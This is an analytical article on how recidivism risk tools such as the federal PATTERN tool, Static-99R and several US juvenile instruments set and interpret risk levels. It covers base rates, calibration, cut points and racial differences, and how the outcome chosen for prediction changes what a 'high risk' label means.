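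PATTERN's scoresheet for violent recidivism among women is less reliable. Among women released in 2009–13, 42% of those classified as high risk were arrested for a violent offense, but among those released in 2019, only 12 of 56 (21%) were. With so few women at that level, chance could account for much of the drop.

These tests probably overstate how well the tool worked in its first year and a half of use, because the consultants calculated every score by computer, while prison staff worked out the levels by hand until August 2021. The National Institute of Justice reports that when the Bureau of Prisons compared the two methods for everyone in custody in November 2020, more than 20% of people had a different level. The methods differed most often on complicated items such as misconduct and courses.

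The rates also vary between groups at the same risk level. Based on the institute's counts for 2019, 56% of Native American men at low risk had reoffended within three years, compared with 20% of Asian men at low risk. Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely to reoffend than white men with the same general score, but 4.9 points more likely to be arrested for a violent crime than white men with the same violent score. Relative to white men, the tool therefore overestimates Black men's risk of reoffending and underestimates their risk of violent arrest. In 2023 the Bureau of Prisons began working with the University of California, Berkeley, on a reconviction measure, which might reduce some of these differences.

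### How cut points depend on the base rate

Hamilton and colleagues explain the usual method of setting risk levels with a hypothetical tool for people on parole, 25% of whom reoffend. The developer starts the high level at the score where the group above it reoffends at twice the base rate, or 50%, and ends the low level where the group below it reoffends at about half the base rate, or 13%. Everyone in between is at moderate risk. If the developer chose other multiples, the same people with the same scores would get different labels, and no statistical test can determine which multiples are right.

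PATTERN's developers, who include Hamilton, Kigerl and Duwe of the Base Rate Project, set the threshold for high risk at 1.66 times the base rate in the first version and 1.5 times in version 1.2. At a base rate of 47%, that lowers the threshold from 78% to 70.5%. Yet about the same share of people ended up at each risk level in both versions. The National Institute of Justice concluded that the developers had chosen how many people should be at each level and then picked multiples to match. For version 1.3, the consultants matched the shares and rates in version 1.2 as closely as they could.

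In April 2022 the attorney general changed the cut points on both general sheets, partly to let more people earn the extra credits and partly to reduce racial disparities in who could earn them, according to the National Institute of Justice's *2022 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2023).

| Men's general sheet | Scores before April 2022 | Share of 2017 releases | Scores after | Share of 2019 releases |
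|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 11 or less | 16.2% | 5 or less | 10.2% |
| Low | 12 to 32 | 26.6% | 6 to 39 | 41.8% |
| Medium | 33 to 44 | 19.0% | 40 to 54 | 24.4% |
| High | 45 or more | 38.2% | 55 or more | 23.6% |

Suppose a 35-year-old man has a high school diploma, an untreated drug problem and five criminal history points, which federal courts assign for earlier sentences. He has no record of violence, escape or misconduct. His age adds 21 points, his criminal history adds 16 and his diploma takes off 2, so he scores 35. That score put him at medium risk before the cut points changed in April 2022, and at low risk afterwards. Once he has kept the low level for two assessments, he can earn the extra 5 days a month, or about 60 days a year. Under the old cut points, he could have reached the low level by completing one course, which takes off 3 points.

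A reader who saw only his label would think his risk had fallen sharply, because about 54% of men at medium risk reoffended under the old cut points and 31% of men at low risk did under the new ones. The reoffending rate for the low level barely changed, from 30.5% for the 2017 releases to 31.4% for the 2019 releases. The level gained higher-risk men like him from medium and lower-risk men from minimum, and their effects on the rate nearly cancelled out.

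The Bureau of Prisons also combines the two sheets by using whichever level is higher. In the 2019 cohort, 1,597 men (4.5%) were at minimum or low risk of any recidivism but at medium or high risk of violence. They left prison before the credit rules took effect in January 2020, but under those rules a man with the same scores could not earn the extra credits. Among all men, a 31% chance of any arrest or return to prison is "low", and a 21% chance of a violent arrest is "medium". That may be a reasonable judgement about harm, but "medium" then refers to a smaller probability than "low".

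### What "high" means in three tools

Ohio and Washington set their risk levels from very different base rates. The next table gives Hamilton and colleagues' figures for the three tools. The PATTERN figures are from version 1.2 and the 2009–13 releases. Hamilton and colleagues call PATTERN's outcome re-arrest, but it also includes returns to federal prison without an arrest.

| | PATTERN | Ohio Risk Assessment System | STRONG-R (Washington) |
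|---|---|---|---|
| People followed | Released federal prisoners | A sample from Ohio's justice system | People on probation and parole |
| Outcome | Arrest or return to federal prison | Re-arrest | New charge |
| Window | Three years | One year | Two years |
| Base rate | 47% | 38% | 25% |
| Lowest level | 10% | 9% | 8% |
| Middle levels | 31% and 55% | 34% and 59% | 25% |
| High level | 75% | 69% | 50% |
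| High rate ÷ base rate | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| Odds at high level ÷ odds for everyone | 3.4 | 3.6 | 3.0 |

Each tool's high level ranks first on a different measure. PATTERN's has the highest rate of recidivism. Washington's has the highest rate as a multiple of its tool's base rate, but this measure favours tools with low base rates. At a base rate of 47%, no group can reoffend at more than 2.1 times the average, because its rate would exceed 100%. Odds have no such ceiling, and Ohio's high level ranks first when the comparison uses them. The last row is also the likelihood ratio of the high label.

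The rate at the high level also depends on how many people are placed there. PATTERN placed 34% of the 2009–13 releases at high risk. A developer who kept the label for the riskiest 10% would get a higher rate and a higher ratio from the same scores. The 2022 changes had a small effect of this kind. The men's rate at the high level was 74.8% for the 2017 releases and 77.5% for the smaller high group in 2019.

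One of the differences, the length of follow-up, can be removed because the National Institute of Justice publishes how many people at each risk level had reoffended after one, two and three years. Combining men and women gives these rates for the 2019 releases.

| PATTERN level | Share of releases | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12.5% | 4.7% | 6.7% | 9.0% |
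| Low | 43.2% | 16.1% | 25.1% | 31.8% |
| Medium | 22.9% | 35.0% | 49.8% | 58.7% |
| High | 21.4% | 53.8% | 69.6% | 77.2% |
| Everyone | 100% | 27.0% | 38.0% | 44.8% |

Within one year, 54% of people at PATTERN's high level had reoffended, compared with 59% at Ohio's second-highest level. Within two years, 25% of people at PATTERN's low level and 50% at its medium level had reoffended. Washington classifies the same 25% rate as moderate risk and the same 50% rate as high risk. On these figures, a person who moved from federal supervision to Washington's could go from medium to high risk without becoming more likely to reoffend.

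Even with equal follow-up windows, the outcomes differ because Washington counts charges rather than arrests. If, hypothetically, prosecutors charged 80 of every 100 people arrested, the 50% charge rate at Washington's high level would correspond to an arrest rate of about 63%, between the rates for PATTERN's medium and high levels. The three tools also cover different people, and police in one state may make arrests that police in another would not. To tell whether Ohio's high-risk group is more dangerous than the federal one, a reader would need both tools' scores for the same people.

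### What most validation studies leave out

Most tools do not come with the figures needed even for this partial comparison. In a review of 11 sentencing tools, Fazel and colleagues found that the AUC ranged from 0.57 to 0.75 in independent studies with more than 500 people. Results tended to look better in small studies and in studies that a tool's developer co-wrote. Most of the studies left out false positive and false negative rates, and nearly all left out calibration, so readers usually cannot tell what a "high risk" label means.

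PATTERN does well by this standard. Its AUC for the 2019 releases was between 0.745 and 0.776 on the four sheets, around the top of the range that Fazel and colleagues found. The consultants who test it did not develop it, though they work under contract to the same department. They also publish the error rates, treating medium or high risk as a flag:

| Sheet | Base rate | PPV | False positive rate | False negative rate |
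|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, general | 46.8% | 68% | 29% | 30% |
| Men, violent | 18.9% | 32% | 38% | 22% |
| Women, general | 31.4% | 61% | 11% | 64% |
| Women, violent | 5.5% | 18% | 7% | 76% |

The two sheets for violent reoffending have AUCs of 0.770 and 0.745, so they rank people nearly as well as the general ones. But about two thirds of the men and four fifths of the women they flag are not arrested for a violent offense within three years. The general sheets make opposite kinds of error for men and women. The men's sheet misses 30% of those who reoffend, while the women's sheet misses 64%, mostly because it places only 19% of women at medium or high risk.

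### The five-level system

Hanson and colleagues (2017) tried to give risk levels the same meaning in every tool. In their system, an agency finds the share of people with a given score who reoffend within two years, and that share determines the level. Level I covers rates up to 5%, level II runs from 5% to 29%, level III from 30% to 49%, level IV from 50% to 84%, and level V starts at 85%. Level III is meant to include the base rate. The levels do not depend on the average in each agency's population, so a low-risk population would have more people at levels I and II.

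Applying the bands to the two-year rates above shows how they would work.

| Tool and level | Two-year rate | Five-level system |
|---|---|---|
| PATTERN, minimum | 6.7% | II |
| PATTERN, low | 25.1% | II |
| PATTERN, medium | 49.8% | On the border of III and IV |
| PATTERN, high | 69.6% | IV |
| Washington, low | 8% | II |
| Washington, moderate | 25% | II |
| Washington, high | 50% | IV |
| PATTERN, men at high risk of violence | 29.4% | II |

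The system puts both PATTERN's "low" and Washington's "moderate" in level II, which removes the contradiction between them. But it also groups PATTERN's minimum and low levels together, although people at the low level were almost four times as likely to reoffend. An agency could avoid this by using individual scores instead of existing levels to sort people. Ohio's levels can't be included in the table because their rates cover only one year.

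In the last row, men at PATTERN's highest level of violent risk fall in the second-lowest of the five bands, because violent arrests are rare. This is a larger difficulty, since the bands are meaningful only if everyone counts the same outcome. Hamilton and colleagues object to the system because agencies define recidivism differently and follow different people. They add that Hanson and colleagues set the bands with limited evidence from mostly Canadian, lower-risk samples, and that few agencies have adopted them.

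The objection about Canada is the weaker of the two. A 40% chance of re-arrest means the same thing in any country, and an agency can check its own records to see which scores correspond to it. The samples matter more for the claim that level III is average. Going by the two-year rates in the three-tool comparison, the average person leaving federal prison in 2019 is at level III (38%), but the average person on Washington's caseload is at level II (25%).

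### Measuring risk against the whole population

The Base Rate Project uses a different reference point, the chance that an ordinary resident has contact with the justice system. For each state and year, Hamilton and colleagues divided the number of people with at least one arrest by the number of residents who could have had one, and did the same for charges and prison admissions. Police arrested 6.15% of Americans in 2000 and 3.21% in 2020. The report describes this as a fall of more than 50%, but the two figures give 48%. The rate fell by a quarter in 2020 alone, which implies that it was about 4.3% in 2019 and that over a third of the whole decline happened in the pandemic year.

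Hamilton and colleagues suggest that agencies could use this rate to define low risk. Once a person's chance of arrest had fallen to that of the average resident, they would no longer count as a greater threat than other residents, and a judge or probation officer could take that into account. The first-year rates for PATTERN's minimum level can be used for a rough test of this definition.

| | Arrested in 2000, all residents | Arrested in 2020, all residents | Minimum level, first year after release in 2019 |
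|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 11.1% | 4.9% | 5.3% |
| Women | 2.2% | 1.3% | 3.3% |

Men at the minimum level were about as likely to be rearrested or returned to prison as the average American man was to be arrested in 2020, and half as likely as the average man in 2000. Women at the minimum level had more than twice the average woman's risk in 2020. By this definition, PATTERN's lowest level would be low risk for men but not for women.

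The comparison also shows that the reference point is unstable. A man with a 7% chance of arrest in a year was well below the average in 2000 and well above it in 2020. Part of that change reflects how often police make arrests rather than a change in the man. The average also varies by region. In 2000 it was about 8% in the West and 4% in the Midwest, so the same man would have been below average in the West and far above it in the Midwest. Differences by race are harder to deal with. Police arrested 17.7% of Black Americans and 5.3% of white Americans in 2000, and 6.0% and 2.9% in 2020. A separate threshold for each group would build the difference in arrest rates into the definition of low risk, and a single threshold would classify fewer Black people as low risk.

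The average resident may not be typical either. If a tenth of a population had a 30% chance of arrest each year and everyone else had a 0.25% chance, the average would be 3.2%, close to the national rate in 2020, but nobody's risk would be near that figure. Someone with a 3.2% chance of arrest would have average risk, yet be about thirteen times as likely to be arrested as most of the population.

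An agency would also have to convert between windows, because the population rates are annual while most tools predict over two or three years. Multiplying an annual rate by three would overstate the three-year rate, since police arrest some of the same people every year. A population rate can mark only the bottom of the scale. An agency could use it to justify ending supervision for someone whose risk has fallen far enough, but not to decide whether the high level should start at Washington's 50% or at PATTERN's 70%.

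## Static-99R and sexual reoffending

Static-99R predicts a much rarer event than PATTERN's general sheets do. Nearly half of the people who leave US federal prisons have the outcome those sheets predict. Static-99R is a scoring sheet for adult men who have been charged with or convicted of a sexual offence, and its tables give the chance that such a man will be charged with or convicted of another. In the samples behind the current tables, 6.7% of men were charged with or convicted of a new sexual offence within five years. Correctional agencies use the score to decide who needs treatment or closer supervision. Evaluators also use it in civil commitment cases, in which a US court decides whether to keep a man detained after his sentence ends.

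### How ten items become a rate

Static-99R has ten items. Age at release counts for between −3 and 1 points, with older men scoring lower, and earlier sexual offences count for up to 3. Each of the other eight items adds one point: never having lived with a partner for two years, non-sexual violence alongside the index offence, earlier non-sexual violence, many earlier sentencing dates, a conviction for a non-contact sexual offence, an unrelated victim, a stranger victim, and a male victim. Total scores run from −3 to 12. A man whose only victim was a woman he did not know scores 2 if he gets no points on the other items, because she counts as both unrelated and a stranger.

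Nearly all of this information is in official files, and *Assessing the Risk of Older Sex Offenders* (2011) suggests that the original version, Static-99, is popular because it is easy to score. Static-99R changed only the points for age.

The next table shows how Helmus, Lee and colleagues (2021) interpret five of the scores in *Static-99R & Static-2002R Evaluators' Workbook*. The recidivism rates are for routine samples, meaning more or less everyone with a sexual offence in a correctional system.

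| Score | Percentile | Risk relative to a score of 2 | Five-year rate | Ten-year rate | Projected twenty-year rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19th | 0.5 | 2.2% | 3.6% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 48th | 1.0 | 4.6% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| 4 | 80th | 1.9 | 9.2% | 13.9% | 17.2% |
| 6 | 94th | 3.8 | 17.6% | 25.0% | 31.2% |
| 8 | 99th | 7.3 (8 or more) | 31.0% | 40.9% | 50.3% |

The percentile and the relative risk only compare a man with others who have a sexual offence on record. A man with a score of 6 ranks above about 94% of them, yet more than four out of five men with that score are not charged with or convicted of a new sexual offence within five years. The tool's "average" risk level covers scores of 1 to 3, which have five-year sexual reoffending rates of 3% to 7%. Its levels come from a five-level system in which the average level has a two-year reoffending rate of 30% to 49%.

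### The same slope from different starting points

The current rates come from a meta-analysis by Lee and Hanson (2021), which Palo Alto University summarises. It combined 12 routine samples followed for five years (7,224 people) and six followed for ten years (1,599 people). Five of the 12 samples are from the United States, three from Canada and four from Europe. The rows of the workbook's five-year table add up to 7,244 people, not 7,224, so one of the two figures is probably a misprint.

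In each sample, Lee and Hanson used logistic regression, which assumes that every extra point multiplies the odds of reoffending by the same amount. If *p* is the probability of reoffending, the model is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *B*₀ + *B*₁ × (score − 2)

The intercept, *B*₀, sets the rate for men with the median score of 2, and the slope, *B*₁, sets how fast the odds rise with the score. Averaged over the samples, the five-year rate at a score of 2 was 4.58%, which makes *B*₀ about −3.04. The published rates imply a slope of about 0.37, so each point multiplies the odds by about 1.45. Going from a score of 2 to 6 multiplies the odds by 4.4, from 0.048 to 0.21, which is a probability of between 17% and 18%.

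The slopes varied between samples no more than expected by chance, but the intercepts differed significantly. Lee and Hanson call the rate at a score of 2 the base rate. It is lower than the 6.7% rate for everyone in the samples because high scorers raise the average.

Helmus, Hanson and colleagues (2012), in *Absolute recidivism rates predicted by Static-99R and Static-2002R sex offender risk assessment*, had found the same pattern in 23 samples with 8,106 people, including some samples that researchers had drawn from high-risk groups. *Stability and Predictive and Incremental Accuracy of the Individual Items of Static-99R* (Helmus and Thornton, 2015) reports that in this wider set, the predicted rate for a score of 2 ranged from 3% to 20% across samples. The next table starts from each of those two rates and applies the slope of 0.37.

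| Score | Sample where a score of 2 means 3% | Sample where a score of 2 means 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 11% |
| 2 | 3% | 20% |
| 4 | 6% | 34% |
| 6 | 12% | 52% |
| 8 | 22% | 70% |

The tool ranks people equally well in both samples. But a man with a score of 6 will probably not reoffend if he is in the first sample, and is slightly more likely than not to reoffend if he is in the second. The rates in the second column probably rise too steeply with score, because Helmus and Thornton found that the items separate reoffenders from others less well in high-risk samples. With the slope of about 0.25 implied by the workbook's high-risk rates, the predicted reoffending rate for a score of 6 would be 40% instead of 52%.

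The margin of error does not show this variation. For a score of 2, the workbook gives a 95% confidence interval of 4.0% to 5.2%. Helmus and Thornton warn that people misread such intervals as limits on one man's risk, when they describe only how precisely researchers know the average for everyone with that score. Two men can reach the same score through entirely different items, and the interval does not reflect how much their risks differ.

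The averaged parameters do not exactly fit even the data that produced them. Applying the published five-year rates to the number of men at each score predicts about 516 reoffenders, but the actual number was 483. This is probably because a meta-analysis gives more weight to samples that estimate the intercept precisely, and precision depends mostly on the number of reoffenders. Samples with few reoffenders therefore get less weight than their size would suggest.

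### From 13% to 7%, and lower

For years the usual reference point was a meta-analysis by Hanson and Bussière (1998). They found that 13% of 23,393 men in 61 studies had reoffended sexually over an average of four to five years (cited in Helmus, 2021, *Estimating the Probability of Sexual Recidivism Among Men Charged or Convicted*). A later analysis by Hanson and colleagues, covering 7,225 men from 20 studies, found rates of 9% after five years, 13% after ten, 18% after twenty and 18.5% after twenty-five.

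Part of the decline comes from who was in the studies. Lussier, Chouinard Thivierge and colleagues (2023), in *Sex Offender Recidivism*, reviewed 808 studies and found that research before the 1980s relied on men in psychiatric wards, many with long histories of sexual offending. Helmus points out that researchers still get their richest data from prisons and intensive treatment programmes, and that nobody has collected samples of men selected for being low risk. When Lee and Hanson used only routine samples, the five-year rate was about 7%.

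Rates are lower still in newer American studies. In Texas, police rearrested 4% of more than 17,000 men for a sexual offence within five years. In both Texas and California, the observed rate was about half what the routine norms of the time predicted, and in a smaller Minnesota study it was less than half. Lee and Hanson's update, which includes the Californian sample, lowered the predicted rate for a score of 2 from 5.6% to 4.6%. The update does not include the Texan sample, which has more than twice as many men as its 12 samples combined. Adding the Texan sample would lower the overall five-year rate from 6.7% to about 4.8%.

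The American records may also miss some offences. Prosecutors may charge a sexually motivated attack as an assault, and a parole officer who learns of a new sexual offence may send the man back to prison in a move recorded only as a "parole revocation". Deportation can lower the rate too. Lee and Hanson report that the tool seemed to overestimate the risk of Latino men in the United States until researchers excluded deported men.

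### What counts, and for whom

The workbook's rates are for a new "charge or conviction", but the 12 samples define reoffending differently. Two use arrests, four use charges and six use convictions.

In 2009 Helmus tested this mixture, the year of release and the type of offence, and none of them seemed to explain much of the difference between samples. But the choice of which offences to count can still matter within a sample. Among men released from prison in Austria, the five-year rate was 6% for any sexual offence and 4% for sexual offences involving contact with a victim. The norms use the broader definition, while some commitment laws are limited to violent or "predatory" acts.

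Evaluators also have to distinguish sexual reoffending from violent reoffending, which usually includes sexual offences and so has the higher rate. *Static 99*, the report on the original tool, tested both outcomes in four groups of men from Canada and the UK and found AUCs of 0.71 for sexual and 0.69 for violent reoffending. Someone who saw only these two similar figures could easily mistake a rate for one outcome for a rate for the other. A violent outcome also counts the sexual attacks that prosecutors charge as assaults, but it includes fights and robberies too.

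The choice between routine and high-risk samples changes the rate more. Hanson, Thornton and colleagues (2016), in *What Sexual Recidivism Rates Are Associated With Static-99R and Static-2002R Scores?*, produced separate norms for high-risk men from five samples totaling 860 men, 19.1% of whom reoffended within five years. The samples include Danish men whom courts had sent for psychiatric evaluation and Canadians whom the authorities had flagged as potentially dangerous.

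One of the five samples became high-risk because of a gap in the records. A Canadian researcher, Haag, identified 663 men whose federal sentences ended in 1995. He had no data on offences committed between a man's release and the end of his sentence, so the analysis left out men released more than 30 days early. That left 198 men whom prisons had held to the last day. In Canada, this requires the parole board to find a significant risk of a serious offence.

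| Score | Routine, five years | High-risk, five years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2% | 7.2% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 11.3% |
| 4 | 9.2% | 17.3% |
| 6 | 17.6% | 25.7% |
| 8 | 31.0% | 36.3% |
| 10 | 48.7% | 48.4% |

If officials selected a man with a low score, something outside the ten items must have led them to do so, such as sexual preoccupation or hostility that a psychologist noticed. Hanson and colleagues think these psychological risk factors are the most likely reason why the same score goes with different reoffending rates in different samples. At a high score, the items capture most of the risk, so the two columns converge.

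Lee and Hanson's figures only partly support their claim that preselection makes relatively little difference from a score of 6 upwards. At a score of 6, the gap between the routine and high-risk rates is about eight percentage points. That is wider than the gap at a score of 2, and it grew when they lowered the routine rates but left the high-risk ones unchanged. The gap becomes small at scores of 9 and 10, which very few men have.

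The evaluator decides which column applies. Helmus and colleagues treat the routine norms as the default and suggest justifying a change with another instrument, such as STABLE-2007, which scores psychological and social problems. If a man's STABLE-2007 score is close to the routine average of 7, the evaluator should keep the routine norms. In 2009 there were four sets of norms, and Abbott and Franklin, who are critics of the tool, call the instructions for choosing among them "confusing and speculative". The choice is simpler now that there are only two sets, but evaluators still have to make it. For a man who scores 4 on the Static-99R, switching from the routine norms to the other set nearly doubles the five-year rate.

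*The 2015 static-99r* offers a third set of figures. It objects that the developers dropped a large sample from a facility at Bridgewater, which left the high-risk group small and its margins of error wide. It proposes restoring the sample and using the resulting rates in commitment cases.

### Offences that nobody detects

All these rates count only offences that reach the police or the courts. Helmus considers 10% a reasonable, though somewhat dated, estimate of the share of sexual offences that victims report. The true reoffending rate is still less than ten times the recorded one, because a man who offends repeatedly has many chances to be caught.

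Suppose that each offence has a 10% chance of detection, independently of the others. A man who commits one offence has a 10% chance of entering the statistics, a man who commits five has a 41% chance, and a man who commits twenty has an 88% chance. Now suppose that 100 men leave prison, ten of them commit twenty offences each, another ten commit one each, and the rest commit none. The true reoffending rate is 20%, but the records would show about 10 of the 20 reoffenders on average, so about half of the reoffenders would go undetected even though 90% of the offences would.

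Estimates of the true reoffending rate vary widely because nobody knows how often men reoffend without being detected. Hanson and colleagues calculated in 2003 that a reoffender's chance of detection could range from 5% to 90%, depending on his risk level. Scurich and John (2019) modelled a group with a recorded five-year reoffending rate of 15% and found that the true rate could be from 19% to 82%.

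Helmus doubts the upper end. Scurich and John assumed that men already known to the police are no more likely to be caught than anyone else, and that a man's rate of offending stays the same as he ages. The first is hard to test because figures on reporting mostly describe people with no earlier sexual offence on record, who make up more than 95% of those arrested for sexual offences. The second conflicts with evidence that people offend less as they get older. Both assumptions raise the estimate, but relaxing them does not establish the correct figure.

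### Projecting twenty years ahead

Civil commitment laws often concern a man's risk over the rest of his life, but few researchers have followed anyone that long. An early shortcut for estimating this risk was to double the five-year rate, which works for typical men but not for those with high scores. At a score of 9, doubling the current five-year rate of 39.5% gives 79%, but the workbook projects 61%.

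The current method starts with the hazard for each year after release, which is the chance that someone who has not yet sexually reoffended will do so that year. Hanson and colleagues (2018) used 105,347 observations, each covering one person over one period, and found that the odds for this hazard fall by the same percentage each year. An analyst can therefore find the first-year hazard that would produce the known five-year rate, reduce it year by year, and add up the new cases.

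A decline of about 12% a year roughly reproduces the workbook's figures. The calculation gives these results for a man with a score of 2.

| Year after release | Chance of a new sexual offence that year, if none so far | Total reoffending by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 4.6% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 6.9% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 8.8% |

The workbook gives the yearly chance of a first sexual offence among people with only non-sexual records as about 0.4%, so this man's risk would fall to that level after about ten years. A conviction for a non-sexual offence in the meantime would delay this by 3.3 years.

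Helmus and colleagues make the projection twice, from the five-year and the ten-year norms, and report the average. The five-year rates come from many more men but must be extrapolated over another fifteen years, while the ten-year rates are based on only 186 reoffenders. The men in the ten-year samples also had higher scores, with 39% scoring 4 or more, compared with 31% in the five-year samples. Partly because of this, the raw ten-year rate of 11.6% is 1.7 times the raw five-year rate, while the ratio at a score of 2 is 1.57.

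The projection assumes that the hazard declines at the same pace for every score and in every country, and that men released now will follow the pattern of men released decades ago. It also treats the risk after twenty years as negligible, which fits the long follow-up, where the reoffending rate rose only half a percentage point between twenty and twenty-five years. Any error in the starting rate carries through to the projection. If the Texan result is right and a score of 8 means a five-year rate of 15.5% instead of 31%, the twenty-year projection falls from 50% to a little under 30%.

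### Ranks or probabilities

Because the rankings are stable across samples and the rates are not, some researchers advise evaluators to report the ranking first. *The key role of base rates* (2025), a *Swiss Medical Weekly* review of 102 studies of Static-99R and three other tools, recommends this. The review used the PPV formula to combine pooled sensitivities and false positive rates from 24 studies with base rates from the tools' original samples and recent national statistics.

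| Type of reoffending | PPV | Share of unflagged people who did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 3–13% | 98.5–98.9% |
| Violent | 22–24% | 91–94% |
| Any | 34–38% | 81% |

The four tools had similar median AUCs, between 0.68 and 0.71, so their PPVs differ largely because the base rates differ. For sexual offences, the tools would flag between 8 and 31 men for each one who reoffended. The high figures in the last column are weak evidence of accuracy, because a tool that flagged nobody would be right almost as often when the outcome is this rare. The review concludes that evaluators should rely mainly on the percentile rank and treat expected rates with caution, because they vary over time and between countries.

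An agency deciding whom to treat first needs only each person's rank on the Static-99R. If it has places for a tenth of its caseload, it only has to know who is in the top tenth. The percentiles come from 2,011 men in four Canadian samples, but Helmus and colleagues found that they also fit Sweden and California acceptably.

A rank can also mislead. Helmus and colleagues report that people judge a man most dangerous when shown a risk ratio or a risk level, and least dangerous when shown a recidivism rate. A jury that hears only "94th percentile" may imagine a risk far above 18%, especially as the public tends to overestimate sexual reoffending. The workbook therefore often favours presenting all the measures together, and warns evaluators against picking whichever suits their side.

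Courts also have a legal reason to ask for probabilities. Twenty US states and the District of Columbia allow civil commitment, and most of their laws imply some threshold of risk. Washington State's is "more likely than not", or above 50%, and a percentile can't show whether a man meets it. Helmus finds it ironic that one of the most serious restrictions on liberty depends on the least reliable number a risk scale provides. She still thinks evaluators should use the number, because the alternative, professional judgement, performs worse. In Minnesota, a committee of prison staff, police, treatment and victim-services professionals considered risk tool results and other information, then assigned risk levels to 441 men. Its levels had little or no relationship to later sexual arrests, while a tool called MnSOST-3 predicted them well on its own.

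On the routine norms, only men with a score of 8 or more, about 1.5% of the total, have a twenty-year rate above 50%. On the high-risk norms, the cutoff is a score of 7. Counting undetected offences would raise the probability, while counting only violent or predatory acts, where the law is limited to those, would lower it. Helmus regards the published rate as a plausible middle estimate and would want strong reasons to move more than ten percentage points from it. For a man with a score of 8, that range runs from 40% to 60%, which includes values on both sides of the legal threshold. For a man with a score of 2, adding ten percentage points would more than triple the five-year rate.

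Local data could narrow the uncertainty, but they accumulate slowly. Norway releases about 300 men a year after prison sentences for sexual offences, according to Sandbukt (2020). If 6.7% reoffended within five years, that would be about 20 men from each year's releases, far too few to estimate a rate for every score. But if the slope is the same everywhere, an agency needs to estimate only the intercept. One year of Norwegian releases would be enough to estimate the odds to within a factor of about one and a half, and five years to within about 20%.

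## Juvenile risk assessments in US states

Juvenile justice agencies in US states disagree on which event a risk tool should predict. A case usually begins with an arrest or a referral, in which the police or someone else sends a young person to the juvenile authorities. If the case reaches court, a judge may find that the young person committed the offence. This finding, called an adjudication, is the juvenile equivalent of a conviction. The judge may then order commitment to the agency's custody, often in a residential facility.

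Siennick and Pupo (2023), in *Exploring Variation in the Strength of Association of a Validated Recidivism Risk*, report that the outcome states most often track is new adjudications or convictions, though only about half of states track it. Follow-up lasts from 6 to 36 months, and slightly more than half of the states continue it into the adult justice system. Even so, by 2020, 42 states had each adopted a single tool for statewide use.

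### Ten agencies and their base rates

In *A Comparison of Risk Assessment Instruments in Juvenile Justice* (Baird, Healy and colleagues, 2013), the National Council on Crime and Delinquency, a non-profit research organisation, tested nine of these tools in ten agencies. It followed young people, mostly from 2007 to 2009 cohorts, for 12 months, or nine months in Arkansas. The main outcome was a new adjudication, but Arkansas and the Arizona juvenile corrections department could supply data only on returns to custody.

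| Agency and group | Young people | Event | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oregon, everyone assessed | 12,370 | New adjudication | 11% |
| Arkansas, released from custody | 119 | Return to custody | 11% |
| Nebraska, released from custody | 597 | New adjudication | 17% |
| Nebraska, probation | 1,077 | New adjudication | 22% |
| Arizona, probation | 7,589 | New adjudication | 24% |
| Virginia, probation | 1,919 | New adjudication | 25% |
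| Georgia, probation | 5,695 | New adjudication | 29% |
| Florida, probation | 27,369 | New adjudication | 36% |
| Arizona, released from custody | 1,265 | Return to custody | 38% |
| Georgia, released from custody | 469 | New adjudication | 39% |
| Florida, released from custody | 11,154 | New adjudication or conviction | 44% |
| Solano County, California, probation | 1,141 | New adjudication | 47% |

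The report's main summary gives 31% for the Georgia releases, but that is the rate for the state's whole sample. The appendix lists 185 new adjudications among the 469 young people, which is 39%.

Some of the variation comes from who enters each cohort. Solano County scored young people when they came to juvenile court and usually put those with low scores on informal probation, which kept them out of the cohort. Only 15% of the cohort was low risk, so its base rate was high. Oregon's cohort included everyone staff had assessed, many of them at intake.

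The rows for Arizona and Georgia releases show almost equal rates, 38% and 39%, but they count different events, which hides a difference between the agencies. Georgia and Florida also recorded returns to custody. Within a year, 14.5% of the Georgia group and 21.9% of the Florida group had returned, with adult prison included in Florida's figure. On that measure, Arizona's rate was more than two and a half times Georgia's. Arizona's young people may have offended more, or its officials may have sent them back more readily.

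### Oregon's low rate

Oregon's base rate of 11% was less than half the rate for Arizona's probation cases, but both agencies also recorded new referrals, which Arizona calls complaints. Weighting the referral rate at each risk level by the number of people at that level gives each agency's overall referral rate.

| | Oregon | Arizona, probation |
|---|---|---|
| New referral or complaint | 28% | 36% |
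| New adjudication | 11% | 24% |
| New adjudications per 100 people referred | 39 | 66 |
| AUC for referral | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| AUC for adjudication | 0.70 | 0.62 |

Baird and colleagues suggest that Oregon may adjudicate fewer cases, have better programmes, or both. Better programmes should also reduce referrals, but Oregon's referral rate was only about a fifth lower than Arizona's, while its adjudication rate was more than half lower. Most of the gap in adjudication rates therefore arose after referral, when officials decided what to do with each case. The researchers conclude that re-arrest is probably the better measure for Oregon.

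The choice of event also affects how much better Oregon's tool appears to be. Its lead in AUC is 0.08 for adjudications and 0.04 for referrals. The report's other summary statistic, the Dispersion Index for Risk (DIFR), shows a larger change. The DIFR measures how far the rates at a tool's risk levels lie from the base rate:

DIFR = √( Σ (*nᵢ* / *N*) × [ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) − ln(*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*))]² )

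Here *P* is the base rate for all *N* people, and *pᵢ* is the rate among the *nᵢ* people at level *i*. A tool scores well if it places many people at levels whose odds are far from the average. For adjudications, Oregon's tool scored 0.71 and Arizona's scored 0.40. For referrals, Oregon's scored 0.56 and Arizona's scored 0.44.

The DIFR uses odds, so a tool can score well where the base rate is low even if its risk levels are only a few percentage points apart. In Oregon, 4.9% of low-risk, 14.1% of moderate-risk and 22.6% of high-risk young people had a new adjudication. The rate for Oregon's high-risk group was lower than the 30.0% rate for low-risk young people on probation in Florida.

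### Two tools on the same boys

Baird and colleagues judged Solano County's tool for boys the most successful of those designed for use in more than one place. It has ten items, and its AUC was 0.68. Florida's much longer Positive Achievement Change Tool (PACT) had AUCs of 0.60 and 0.62 for boys on probation, one for each of the two scores it combines.

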